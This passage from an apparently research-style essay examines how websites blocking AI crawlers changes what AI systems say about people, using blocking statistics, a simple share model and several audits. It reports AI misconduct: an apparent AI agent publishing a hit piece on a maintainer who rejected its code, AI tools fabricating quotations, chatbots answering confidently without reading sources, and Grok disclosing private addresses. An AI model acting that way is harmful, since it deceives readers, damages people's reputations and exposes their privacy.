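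Delivery networks are also changing their defaults, which affects far more sites. In *Your site, your rules* (2026), Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling bots, announced new default settings for domains that join it from 15 September 2026. On pages with ads, these would block training crawlers and "agents" but still allow search crawlers. Cloudflare counts a chatbot fetching a page at a user's request as an agent, and says customers can opt out of the new defaults. Estwick's site has no ads, so the defaults would not affect it. But they would block training crawlers and agents from the articles of a new local news site that runs ads, perhaps without its editor noticing.

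Some sites have become more open to AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that the number of rules explicitly allowing GPTBot tripled in the year to September 2026. That is a vendor's reading of Cloudflare's data, and the starting number was probably small.

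### Why the percentages disagree

Websites outside news are much less likely to refuse AI crawlers. HasData, which sells web scraping, applied one method to two samples and found that 10.3% of the most popular websites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 56.4% of news publishers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, found hardly any refusals among 569 software start-ups. Even within news, the rate depends on which outlets are sampled. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that half of about 500 major publishers worldwide refused no AI crawlers.

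Estimates of how many sites block AI crawlers can depend as much on how researchers count ambiguous cases as on which sites they sample. On 25 November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) reported that 25.2% of the top 10,000 websites with a determinable policy disallowed GPTBot. Four days later, AnswerIndex revised the figure to 16.8%, though no website had changed. It had originally counted 715 sites as disallowing every crawler because their servers denied access to robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions, so AnswerIndex removed the 715 sites from the count. The correction also cut the figure for OAI-SearchBot from 16.2% to 6.7%.

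The table gives the share of sites that refuse OpenAI's training and search crawlers in robots.txt.

| Sample | When | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top news sites, UK and US | 2025 | 62% | 49% | BuzzStream |
| 70 large publishers | July 2026 | 56% | 23% | FT Strategies |
| About 500 news publishers worldwide | 2026 | 38% | 20% | IPTC |
| Top 10,000 websites, if robots.txt was readable | November 2026 | 17% | 7% | AnswerIndex |
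| Top million websites | September 2025 | 11% | Not given | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 2% | Under 1% | Mehri and colleagues |

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the percentages have different bases. AnswerIndex's 16.8% is a share of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt file it could read. As a share of all 10,000 sites, it would be about 11%, which is closer to HasData's 7.9% and to the 8.4% in Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*.

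That title refers to a different number. Zyte, another scraping company, studied 11,100 popular landing pages and found that 12.7% of sites refused an AI crawler by name. It added another 27.2% that, by its count, refuse all bots through a rule under an asterisk. The 27.2% figure is hard to reconcile with other work. Liu and colleagues found such blanket rules on fewer than 2% of consistently popular sites, and Mehri and colleagues found none among the start-ups. Zyte sells ways around website blocks, so it benefits if the web looks closed, but its 12.7% figure is in line with what others have measured.

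Search Engine Journal's *More Sites Blocking LLM Crawling* reports that GPTBot reached 84% of the five million websites in the web host Hostinger's logs in August 2025 but only 12% that November, while OAI-SearchBot's reach rose from 52% to 68% between June and November. Hostinger attributed the fall to businesses blocking AI training, but its logs record visits and can't distinguish a blocked crawler from one that stopped visiting. Only about a tenth of the top million sites blocked GPTBot in robots.txt that September, so it is unlikely that millions of small businesses changed their files within three months. OpenAI may have crawled less, or someone upstream of the site owners may have blocked GPTBot for all of them.

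Robots.txt files do not always do what their owners intended. Tobitt reported that Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards group IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that his organisation had found "a lot of typos" in their files. Some publishers counted as open probably believe they have opted out.

### The sites that describe private people

Most people never appear in a national newspaper. Online, they are more likely to appear on a personal site, in a staff profile, in a forum thread or in a people-search service, which compiles names, addresses and relatives from public records. Data on which of these sites block AI crawlers are patchy.

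For personal sites, the best source is still the 2024 survey of artists' websites by Liu and colleagues, in which whether a site blocked AI crawlers depended mostly on its hosting company. Every portfolio on Carbonmade refused them, because Carbonmade put the rule in every site's robots.txt file. No site on ArtStation, Wix, Weebly, Shopify or Adobe Portfolio refused them in robots.txt, although Weebly's servers blocked ClaudeBot and ArtStation's challenged all automated visitors. It is not known whether consultants, doctors or tradespeople use the same hosts in similar proportions.

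Employers' sites appear to be mostly open, at least among start-ups. Of the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues checked, 18 refused a training crawler, three refused a search crawler and 467 did not mention AI crawlers. The researchers work for a company that measures visibility in AI answers, but they fixed their rules before collecting the data and published every denominator. They point out that start-ups' websites "exist to be found", which is less true of hospital or town council websites.

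Universities look similar. The digital agency Axelerant (2026) audited 64 UK institutions and could read 52 robots.txt files, of which 48 named no AI crawler. The agency concluded that almost none had made a decision. Among the top million websites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.0% of education sites refused GPTBot, but that category also includes schools and science sites.

None of these studies reports separately on forums, encyclopedias or people-search sites, and the only evidence on forums is from individual sites. Mumsnet, a British parenting forum included in BuzzStream's list of news sites, refused some training crawlers but no retrieval crawlers. Stack Exchange, which runs question-and-answer sites for programmers and others, lifted its restriction on GPTBot after signing a deal with OpenAI.

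If the patterns for start-ups and universities hold more widely, Estwick's own site is probably open and the newspaper article about her is the page most likely to be closed. An AI system would then have her own account and the former client's, but not the independent reporting that might help it choose between them.

### From sites to people

The 60% figure for reputable sites counts each site once, however many articles it has about a given person, so it can't be used to predict how much of that person's coverage is closed to AI crawlers. If a town councillor's whole press record is twelve articles in one local paper, that paper's choice determines whether crawlers can reach all of them or none. A film star with coverage on thousands of sites would lose little if any one of them opted out.

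The misinformation sites in these studies are also the wrong comparison for most people. Media Bias/Fact Check rates publications that cover topics such as politics and health, and few of them are likely to have written about a water consultant. The page that could hurt Estwick is a forum thread, which the ratings don't cover. Whether misinformation sites are open to AI crawlers matters more to a politician or a vaccine researcher.

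An open page may still not be used in an AI system's answer, because a crawler may never visit it or a search may rank it too low for the model to read. Content from a site that refuses crawlers in robots.txt may still reach AI systems, even if the crawlers obey. FT Strategies notes that El País refuses PerplexityBot although its owner, PRISA Media, has a partnership with Perplexity, and that publishers can supply articles to AI companies through private feeds, which a count of robots.txt files won't detect.

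## What fills the gap when a page is closed

How much a closed page changes the description of a person depends on what else AI systems can read about them. A simple model illustrates this. Sort the pages about a subject into f first-party pages, g fair third-party pages and h hostile pages. If an AI system can read them all and gives each one the same weight, the hostile share of its material is

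h / (f + g + h)

Equal weights are unrealistic and the page counts are invented, so the results are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose Estwick's site has two pages about her, four outlets have each published one fair article about her, and two forum threads attack her. A politician also has two pages of his own, but there are 40 fair articles about him and eight hostile ones.

| What closes | Hostile share for Estwick | Hostile share for the politician |
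|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 8 (25%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| The subject's own site | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) |
| Three quarters of the fair articles | 2 of 5 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Both | 2 of 3 (67%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

Closing the subject's own site multiplies the hostile share by (f + g + h)/(g + h). This factor is 1.33 for Estwick, whose own pages are a quarter of the total, and 1.04 for the politician, who can opt out with almost no effect on the balance of what remains. In both cases, the outlets' decisions matter more than the subject's own. If outlets closed 60% of the fair articles about the politician, his hostile share would nearly double to 31%. About 60% of reputable news sites refuse at least one AI crawler.

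Hostile pages can close too, which would lower the share. Ranking also matters, especially for the politician. *The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026), a study by Goodie, a firm that tracks how often AI systems mention brands, reports that AI answers cite three to eight sources. A system could therefore use every page about Estwick but only a few of the politician's fifty. In the model, closing a page also removes its information, but if another site holds a copy, closing the original may change nothing.

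### Training without the closed pages

Copies matter a great deal in training. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how opt-outs affect a model's performance. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of web text taken from Common Crawl, and made a second version without the sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the text. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from each version.

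The two models did equally well on general knowledge. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the closed sites averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, the average was 42.6%.

The researchers attribute this mainly to repetition, since other sites republish articles or report the same facts. In the full collection, 0.35% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. After they removed the closed sites, 0.27% still did, often because another site had republished the article.

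The model trained without closed sites did worse with facts from tables and lists, and with false statements written to mislead language models. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such statements. Its training text also contained slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogs.

To test more specific knowledge, the team prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The researchers interpret this as a loss of knowledge, but with 1,000 questions, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

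None of the main tests measures how well models recall facts about particular people, although some of the news questions and political claims presumably involve politicians. If the explanation based on repetition is right, famous people would probably lose little, because hundreds of sites repeat the main facts about them. Estwick's degree appears only on her own site, so nothing would replace it. Larger models may also lose more, because they seem to retain more of this kind of detail when it is in their training data. On the same New York Times questions, existing Qwen2.5 models scored from 24.4% at half a billion parameters to 36.4% at seven billion. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the loss from opt-outs grows with model size.

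A model asked about a fact missing from its training data may admit that it doesn't know or make something up. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how often each happens. Bridgman and Owen asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Some of the events happened after a model's training data ended, so it could not have learned about them.

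The cheaper ChatGPT model nevertheless gave a substantive answer about 72% of those later stories, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. When asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began when a water main broke, the model described flash floods and overwhelmed storm drains. The cheaper Grok model answered 68% of the time, and 88% of its answers were wrong. The cheaper Claude model answered only 7% of the time and otherwise declined. More capable models guessed less often, 24% of the time for OpenAI's and 41% for xAI's.

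These questions came from real headlines, so each one gave the model a topic to elaborate on. A manager who asks "Why did Nora Estwick lose the pumping station contract?" also supplies a premise. One reason to be cautious about the comparison between companies is that Bridgman and Owen used AI tools, mainly Claude, throughout the project, including to classify the answers.

The audit also found that the models' answers rarely indicate where their information came from. When the events fell within the training period, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of them, but 92% of those answers gave no source. If a model had learned the fraud accusation against Estwick from the forum, its answers might not mention the forum.

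### When a system cannot fetch a page

During a search, a system that cannot read Estwick's biography may find the same text elsewhere. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a case of this with a news article. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a USA Today article.

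If a crawler is blocked from a page but finds a syndicated copy, the description hardly changes, because the copy keeps the original wording. Private people's pages rarely have such good copies. The closest substitute for Estwick's might be an old conference programme, which would describe her as she was at the time.

Perhaps more often, the system finds a different account of the same events. Bridgman and Owen tested this by asking four models about 140 articles from February 2026, some free and some paywalled, this time with web search on. A paywall differs from an opt-out, but it also closes a page to readers who lack permission. The answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time for paywalled articles and 70% for free ones.

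In most cases the models had found the story elsewhere. In Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites*, Bridgman explains that some systems look for a free version when they meet a paywall, as a reader might. In the logs, a few models cited paywalled addresses and reproduced long passages, so the 64% also includes some articles that the models reached directly.

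Of the AI answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting, 51% differed from it in some respect. Bridgman and Owen caution that a difference is not necessarily an error, since an answer could accurately reflect another outlet's version. Relying on another version may be harmless for a news event, but when the subject is a person in a dispute, that version could be their opponent's.

Readers would often be unable to tell whose version they had received. By default, 52% of the answers contained a link to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named any Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, between 1% and 16% named the outlet. When the researchers named the outlet in the question and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. If the utility manager thought to ask the chatbot which source called Estwick a fraud, it might well answer.

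Bridgman and Owen conclude that a paywall protects only reporting that no other outlet has. News outlets cover the same elections and interest rate decisions, so closing one article leaves many others. But nobody else has written an account of Estwick's fifteen years of work. If her site is closed to crawlers, its information is much more likely to disappear than the information in a national news story.

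A licence can keep a blocked publisher's work in an AI system's answers. The Associated Press blocks all of OpenAI's crawlers, yet ElBermawy found that 80% of the agency's citations came from ChatGPT, which he attributes to its 2023 licensing deal with OpenAI. If the agency had written about Estwick, ChatGPT could use the article despite the block, while a competing AI system without a deal might not.

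Licences do not guarantee that a system will find the right page. In the Tow Center test, ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the newspaper allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner had a deal with OpenAI. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately.

A system may also have only a fragment of the closed page. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* suggests, as an educated guess, that some systems cite pages based on the title, address and short snippet that a search engine returns, without opening them. This would explain why a cited page sometimes doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. In Estwick's case, a title such as "Nora Estwick, independent water consultant" would show her profession but not what she had done.

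When an AI tool can't read a page, the most honest response is to say so, but the tools in the Tow Center test seldom did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. Together, the eight tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The tools also invented web addresses, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

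The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the task was not especially hard. Blocking does not explain most of the failures. No publisher in the sample blocked Copilot, yet it declined to answer more often than any other tool. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google to use their pages in Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

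Some tools also identified articles that a block should have kept them from reading. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that refused its crawler, and the free version identified all ten from National Geographic, which also blocked the crawler. CJR notes that Perplexity may have ignored robots.txt but could also have found references to the articles on other sites.

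The researchers ran each query once, and they could see robots.txt files but not blocks at the server. Their test is nearly two years old, and the Canadian audit suggests that better models guess less. The test is still useful evidence that an AI search tool can fail to find a page and still produce a confident answer.

### Two counts of citations to blocked sites

If blocking usually led to fabrication or substitution, citations to blocked sites should become rare. Two companies that sell services to marketers have counted such citations, and their results seem to conflict. BuzzStream reports that 70.6% of top news sites that block ChatGPT-User still appear in AI citations. Goodie recorded no ChatGPT citations to The New York Times, which blocks OpenAI's crawlers.

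BuzzStream's figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT because it combines ChatGPT with three other systems. The company collected four million citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and counted a site if it appeared anywhere among them. Google runs the last three and has no reason to obey a rule addressed to ChatGPT-User, so a newspaper could disappear from ChatGPT and still be counted because AI Overviews cited it.

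It is also unclear what the percentage measures. BuzzStream gives 70.6% for ChatGPT-User, 82.4% for OAI-SearchBot and 88.2% for GPTBot, which match 12, 14 and 15 out of 17. If each figure were a share of the sites blocking that crawler, each group would probably have to contain 17 sites or a small multiple of 17. But in BuzzStream's earlier count, far more top news sites blocked GPTBot than ChatGPT-User, so the groups should differ in size.

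A summary table on the same page labels the figures as the percentage of cited sites that block each crawler. That would fit the arithmetic and mean that 12 of 17 cited news sites blocked ChatGPT-User. The figures would not measure how many blocking sites are never cited.

On either reading, a site can still be "cited at all" after a large fall in how often it is cited. A site counts the same whether it appears once or, like Yahoo, almost 30,000 times. BuzzStream has no figures from before the sites blocked the crawlers and no comparison with similar sites that didn't block them, so its data cannot show whether blocking reduced citations.

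In BuzzStream's one result for ChatGPT alone, about 3,900 of some 5,600 citations, or 70%, went to sites that block ChatGPT's retrieval crawlers. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT leaves out blocked sites. Licences could explain some of these citations, as they do for the Associated Press, and a few heavily cited publishers could make up most of the total.

Goodie recorded 31 million citations across 11 AI products from October 2025 to July 2026. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited nytimes.com, and Claude cited it once. Grok cited it 37,642 times, AI Overviews 8,007 times, Perplexity 4,303 times and AI Mode 2,527 times.

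The difference between Google's products makes these numbers more credible. The Times blocks Google-Extended and, as expected from that rule's limited scope, is missing from Gemini's citations but appears in those of AI Overviews and AI Mode. ElBermawy concludes that blocking works against companies that honour it, and the evidence supports him for these three assistants.

The Times is an unusual case, however, because it is suing OpenAI for training on its articles without permission. The lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason beyond robots.txt to keep Times articles out of its answers, so an ordinary local paper that blocks OAI-SearchBot might not be missing from answers as completely. The count for Grok is also ambiguous, because we can't tell from a citation whether Grok fetched the page itself or got its contents from somewhere else.

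The two datasets suggest that a block removes some sites from some systems, while other sites stay visible through licences, other companies' products or search listings. The effect on Estwick would depend on which chatbot the manager used. If the newspaper that quoted her had the same blocks as the Times, its article could be missing from ChatGPT but present in Grok.

Neither company reports what ChatGPT cited instead of the Times, or whether its answers became less accurate. Both drew their questions largely from commercial topics, such as industries and brands. News made up less than 2% of the citations Goodie recorded each month. That share might be quite different for questions about a named politician or a person who has been in the news.

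### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A case from February 2026 seems at first to combine a hostile page that AI crawlers could read, a reply from its subject that they were blocked from reading, and invented statements in place of that reply. Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An account called MJ Rathbun, apparently run by an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision), proposed a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners.

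According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of gatekeeping, and quotes its claim that he rejected the code because he "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

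It is still not certain that the agent acted alone. 404 Media pointed out that a human could have been pretending to be an AI. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written it without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it and a 5% chance that no agent was involved.

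Shambaugh published his own account the next day or soon after, and followed it with several more posts. jmason.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that a person who found the attack by searching his name would be "extremely confused", but would hopefully ask him about it or read the original discussion. He wondered how another AI agent would interpret the attack.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up post, Shambaugh wrote that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to the attack and less where they had read his reply or the full discussion. His count was informal and he was hardly neutral, but the pattern fits the concern behind the share model, because people judged him more harshly when the hostile page was the one they saw.

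Shambaugh's blog was set to block AI scrapers, and he had tried to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. A chatbot might therefore have been able to read the attack but not his answer to it. When he asked several chatbots to research the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation, so he couldn't tell how they would have described him.

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with several quotations, supposedly from his blog, that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that the line between human intentions and a machine's output would become harder to trace. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), published two days later, confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

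404 Media reports that the article came down the day it was published, whereas TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it stayed up for two days. While it was up, a reputable outlet was a source of false statements about Shambaugh. Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that the outlet's publisher had dismissed Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, by the end of the month.

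Shambaugh suspected that his block had caused the error. His "guess" was that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect quotations or write the article, and that it had invented quotations when it could not open his page. This would have been a clear example of an opt-out leading to fabrication.

Edwards gave a different explanation in a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He was working from bed with a fever and wanted to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. He first tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. By his account, it refused because the post's description of harassment conflicted with its content policy. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words and did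 not check against the blog.

Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* combined the two explanations. It reported Shambaugh's guess as fact, saying that Claude returned an error because he protected his blog from AI crawlers. The statement from Edwards, the reporter who made the mistake, gave a different cause.

Edwards's account deserves more weight than Shambaugh's because Edwards was describing his own actions, though he relied on his memory of a day when he was ill. Chatbots also refused in Shambaugh's own tests, which makes a refusal on policy grounds plausible. Edwards could have mistaken a failed page request for a policy refusal, in which case the block helped send him to ChatGPT. But he says he pasted the post into ChatGPT himself. If so, ChatGPT had the text, and opening the blog to AI crawlers would not have stopped it from paraphrasing the post.

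## What studies find in AI answers about people and organisations

The invented quotations about Shambaugh are one serious case of an AI system misrepresenting someone. To measure how often this happens, researchers run audits, in which they put many questions to a system and check the answers. Few audits include questions like the utility manager's, "Who is Nora Estwick?" Most examine related problems, such as which pages a system cites about a company, whether the doctors it recommends exist, or which personal details a model associates with a name.

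### Whose pages the answers cite

Companies nearly always have their own websites, so answers about brands are a good test of how much AI systems rely on first-party pages. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed about 131,500 citations from Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI systems. The questions, in 12 languages, were about 66 brands, mostly from Nordic, Baltic and central European countries. Only 17.6% of the citations led to websites associated with a brand. The share was 21% for Perplexity, 16% for OpenAI and 6% for Gemini.

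These figures are rough. Software sorted the websites, and no human checked a sample of its decisions. The brand-associated category includes some dealerships and sister companies, and it probably misses some brand-owned sites. Small technical choices also affect the results a great deal. Google's redirect addresses initially hid the real sites behind Gemini's citations, so the data showed one company website among about 23,000 citations, compared with 1,477 after a correction. An earlier version of the paper gave a brand-owned share of 14.3%, which Żatuchin withdrew in November 2026 because it could not be reproduced. Żatuchin also works for a company that sells brand-tracking tools.

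The share model from the previous section still gives a rough estimate. If citations reflect how much a system relies on each page, closing every brand-associated site would multiply the hostile share by 1/(1 − 0.176), or about 1.21, raising a 10% share to about 12%. But the audit did not record which brands blocked AI crawlers, so some of the other citations may already be substitutes for closed pages.

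No site dominates the remaining 82.4%. Wikipedia was the most cited domain in 11 of the 12 languages, but it received no more than 5.7% of the citations in any of them. In a separate Polish dataset, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, compared with 297 for Polish Wikipedia. Żatuchin cautions that four sites have more chances to be cited than one, and that the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. Still, a company that watches only its Wikipedia article could miss pages that AI systems cite more often.

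Some of the cited pages were written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted 712 English queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the unique sources. The queries were about politics, health and the environment, so the share could be quite different for questions about a named person. AI-generated text can be accurate, but Allaham and Diakopoulos worry about its quality, partly because reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They did not test whether blocking leads systems to cite more AI-generated text.

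### The same questions with and without web search

Instead of asking about Estwick by name, a utility manager might just as naturally ask "Which water consultant should I hire?" Estwick then faces a different risk, that the system recommends someone else or a person who doesn't exist. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, tested recommendations of this kind in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. A typical prompt was "What is the best primary care doctor in Denver? Name your top 3."

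In August 2026 the researchers put 2,010 prompts to a commercial model, gpt-5.6-terra, first with web search turned off and then with it turned on. Another model extracted the recommended names, and the researchers checked its work against 150 answers that people had labelled. They then searched official registers of doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms for each name in the right city.

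| Recommended provider | In the register, without search | In the register, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

Some of the names counted as missing from the register belong to real providers that are in the suburbs or have changed their names, so the true shares are higher. The contrast between the two columns is more reliable because the same matching rule applies to both. Search made the biggest difference for doctors and nursing homes. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that this is because there is little about each one on the web, although they did not measure coverage. In this respect, a consultant with one site and two press mentions is more like a doctor than a hospital.

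Without search, a model could name a real doctor by chance. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on a larger set of prompts. About 4% of the doctors it named matched a clinician in the right city. Every prompt asked for primary care, yet only 11.4% of the matching clinicians worked in it, compared with 13.5% of clinicians nationally. The model had apparently produced common American names that happened to belong to local doctors. The commercial model, however, had learned some real doctors' names, since about 80% of its matches without search were in primary care. But among the doctors it named who were not in the register for that city, 46% shared a name with a clinician elsewhere. A patient who looked up such a name could mistake that clinician's record for confirmation of the model's answer.

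Search also changed which firms the model recommended. In the United States, financial advisory firms must disclose criminal, regulatory and civil cases to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and about 5.1% of registered firms had such cases. The share was 18.3% among firms that the commercial model recommended from memory and 1.7% among those it recommended with search. Part of the gap arises because large firms have more cases and the model favoured large firms when it answered from memory. Among recommended firms with more than 100 employees, the share was 31.5% without search and 8.8% with it, compared with 22.6% among all registered firms of that size.

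Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the result to the press coverage that enforcement actions attract, which makes a firm's name easier for a model to recall. If so, coverage that should have counted against a firm made the model more likely to recommend it. They could not inspect the training data, so this remains a guess, but it gives reason to doubt that a model's memory is a neutral fallback when pages are closed to crawlers.

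AI systems gave better recommendations where they cited better sources. For nursing homes, 36% of the citations pointed to government sites, and the recommended homes averaged 4.4 stars out of five in official ratings, compared with a local average of 2.9. For doctors, only 0.3% of the citations pointed to government sites. Those answers relied on appointment-booking pages and health systems' marketing pages, and the researchers found no clear gain in quality. Answers about individual professionals may therefore depend heavily on pages that the professionals or their employers wrote, even though brands' own sites made up a minority of the citations in Żatuchin's data. If a hospital group blocked AI crawlers from its staff profiles, AI systems might lose most of their material on its doctors.

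The commercial results come from one model on one day. An earlier audit, which Ibrahim and Zaki summarise, suggests that the problem is not limited to that model. In that audit, Haupt and colleagues sent chatbots 40,500 queries about orthopaedic surgeons in four cities. The chatbots refused just over half of the queries, and fewer than half of the recommendations the researchers coded were for valid surgeons.

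### What models say about named people

Staufer and Morehouse (2026) come closer to the question about Estwick in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, which tests what eight models associate with a name when they cannot search the web. Their software gave each model unfinished sentences, such as a name followed by "lives in" and the first two letters of a possible answer, and asked it to complete the last word. The sentences covered 50 personal features, from date of birth to net worth, for 100 famous people and 100 invented names.

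For the famous people, the researchers compared the completions with Wikidata, a public database of facts. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of known facts it found. A perfect score is 1. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 0.47, while the two weakest models, both small, scored below 0.2. The larger models did very well on gender, native language and date of birth, but poorly on net worth and step-parents.

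The scoring was strict. When Grok-3 gave Schloss Bellevue, the presidential palace in Berlin, as the workplace of German president Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the answer counted as an error because Wikidata listed "Berlin". But some mistakes were real and surprisingly consistent. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when completing the sentence about which hand a person uses. A user who checked an answer by asking the same question five times could therefore get the same wrong reply each time.

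Staufer and Morehouse also tested GPT-4o on the names of ordinary EU residents, in studies with 303 participants. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. This doesn't show it had read about them, because a name alone is a strong clue to gender and language. The researchers point out that the model also got less common traits right, such as blue eyes, when most people in the world have brown eyes. But blue eyes are common in much of Europe, so the worldwide figure is the wrong baseline for a European name.

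A model can therefore produce a plausible description of Nora Estwick without having any information about her. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that models tend to group rarely mentioned people together and may invent details when the prompt contains little to tell them apart. The sentence-completion test may exaggerate how often this happens in conversation, because it told the model to output only the missing word, which discouraged answers such as "I don't know".

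Two models built by Swiss public research institutions refused the vast majority of requests for information about private people, according to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). The safety team tested the models by hand before release, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Some prompts asked for biographies, and others tried to make the models confirm a lawsuit that never happened. The results varied considerably by language and by name. When the models did answer, they added disclaimers or wrote something too vague to identify a real person. They almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in Serbian.

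The exception matters for people whose names come up mainly in smaller languages, but the report gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. The refusals may reflect general caution more than specific caution about private people. On a benchmark for excessive refusal, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% of prompts at an early stage of its final training and 81.5% at the end. A model should refuse some of those prompts, so only the increase is informative.

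Apertus's developers honour crawler opt-outs retroactively, removing pages from older crawls if the site has since opted out. They also filter out personal information. A model trained this way should have less information about private people than most models do, and in this test Apertus usually refused to answer instead of inventing details. But without a second version trained on the opted-out pages as well, nobody can tell how much of that behaviour comes from the missing data and how much from training the model to refuse.

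Other products withhold far less. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four more. These accurate answers were harmful because they disclosed where private people live or work. Whether an AI system withholds information about a private person, invents it or discloses it seems to depend at least as much on the product as on the pages available.

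Politicians have more coverage, but it is uneven. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research the careers of public officials, shows that more evidence is available for some countries than for others. According to the paper, such systems may under-represent political figures from outside the United States and those whose coverage is not in English. An AI biography of a Slovak mayor could therefore be thinner than that of an American mayor, even if no site in either country blocked a crawler.

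### Which errors a closed page could explain

*Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) sorts errors about people into eight categories by what is wrong in the answer: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. For instance, calling a whistleblower in a bribery case a convicted offender is a role error. Sorting errors by where they came from, as in the table below, is more useful for judging the effect of an opt-out.

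| Origin of the error | Example | Could a closed first-party page contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports it | A doctor who does not exist | Yes, if the system guesses a fact that only the closed page gave |
| A bad source supports it | A wrong fee copied from a forum | Yes, if the closed page would have corrected it |
| It is true of someone else | Two people's careers merged into one | Sometimes, if the closed page would have told them apart |
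| It used to be true | A former employer given as the current one | Yes, if nobody else reported the change |
| It is true but one-sided | One complaint fills half the answer | Yes, if the closed page held most of the other material |
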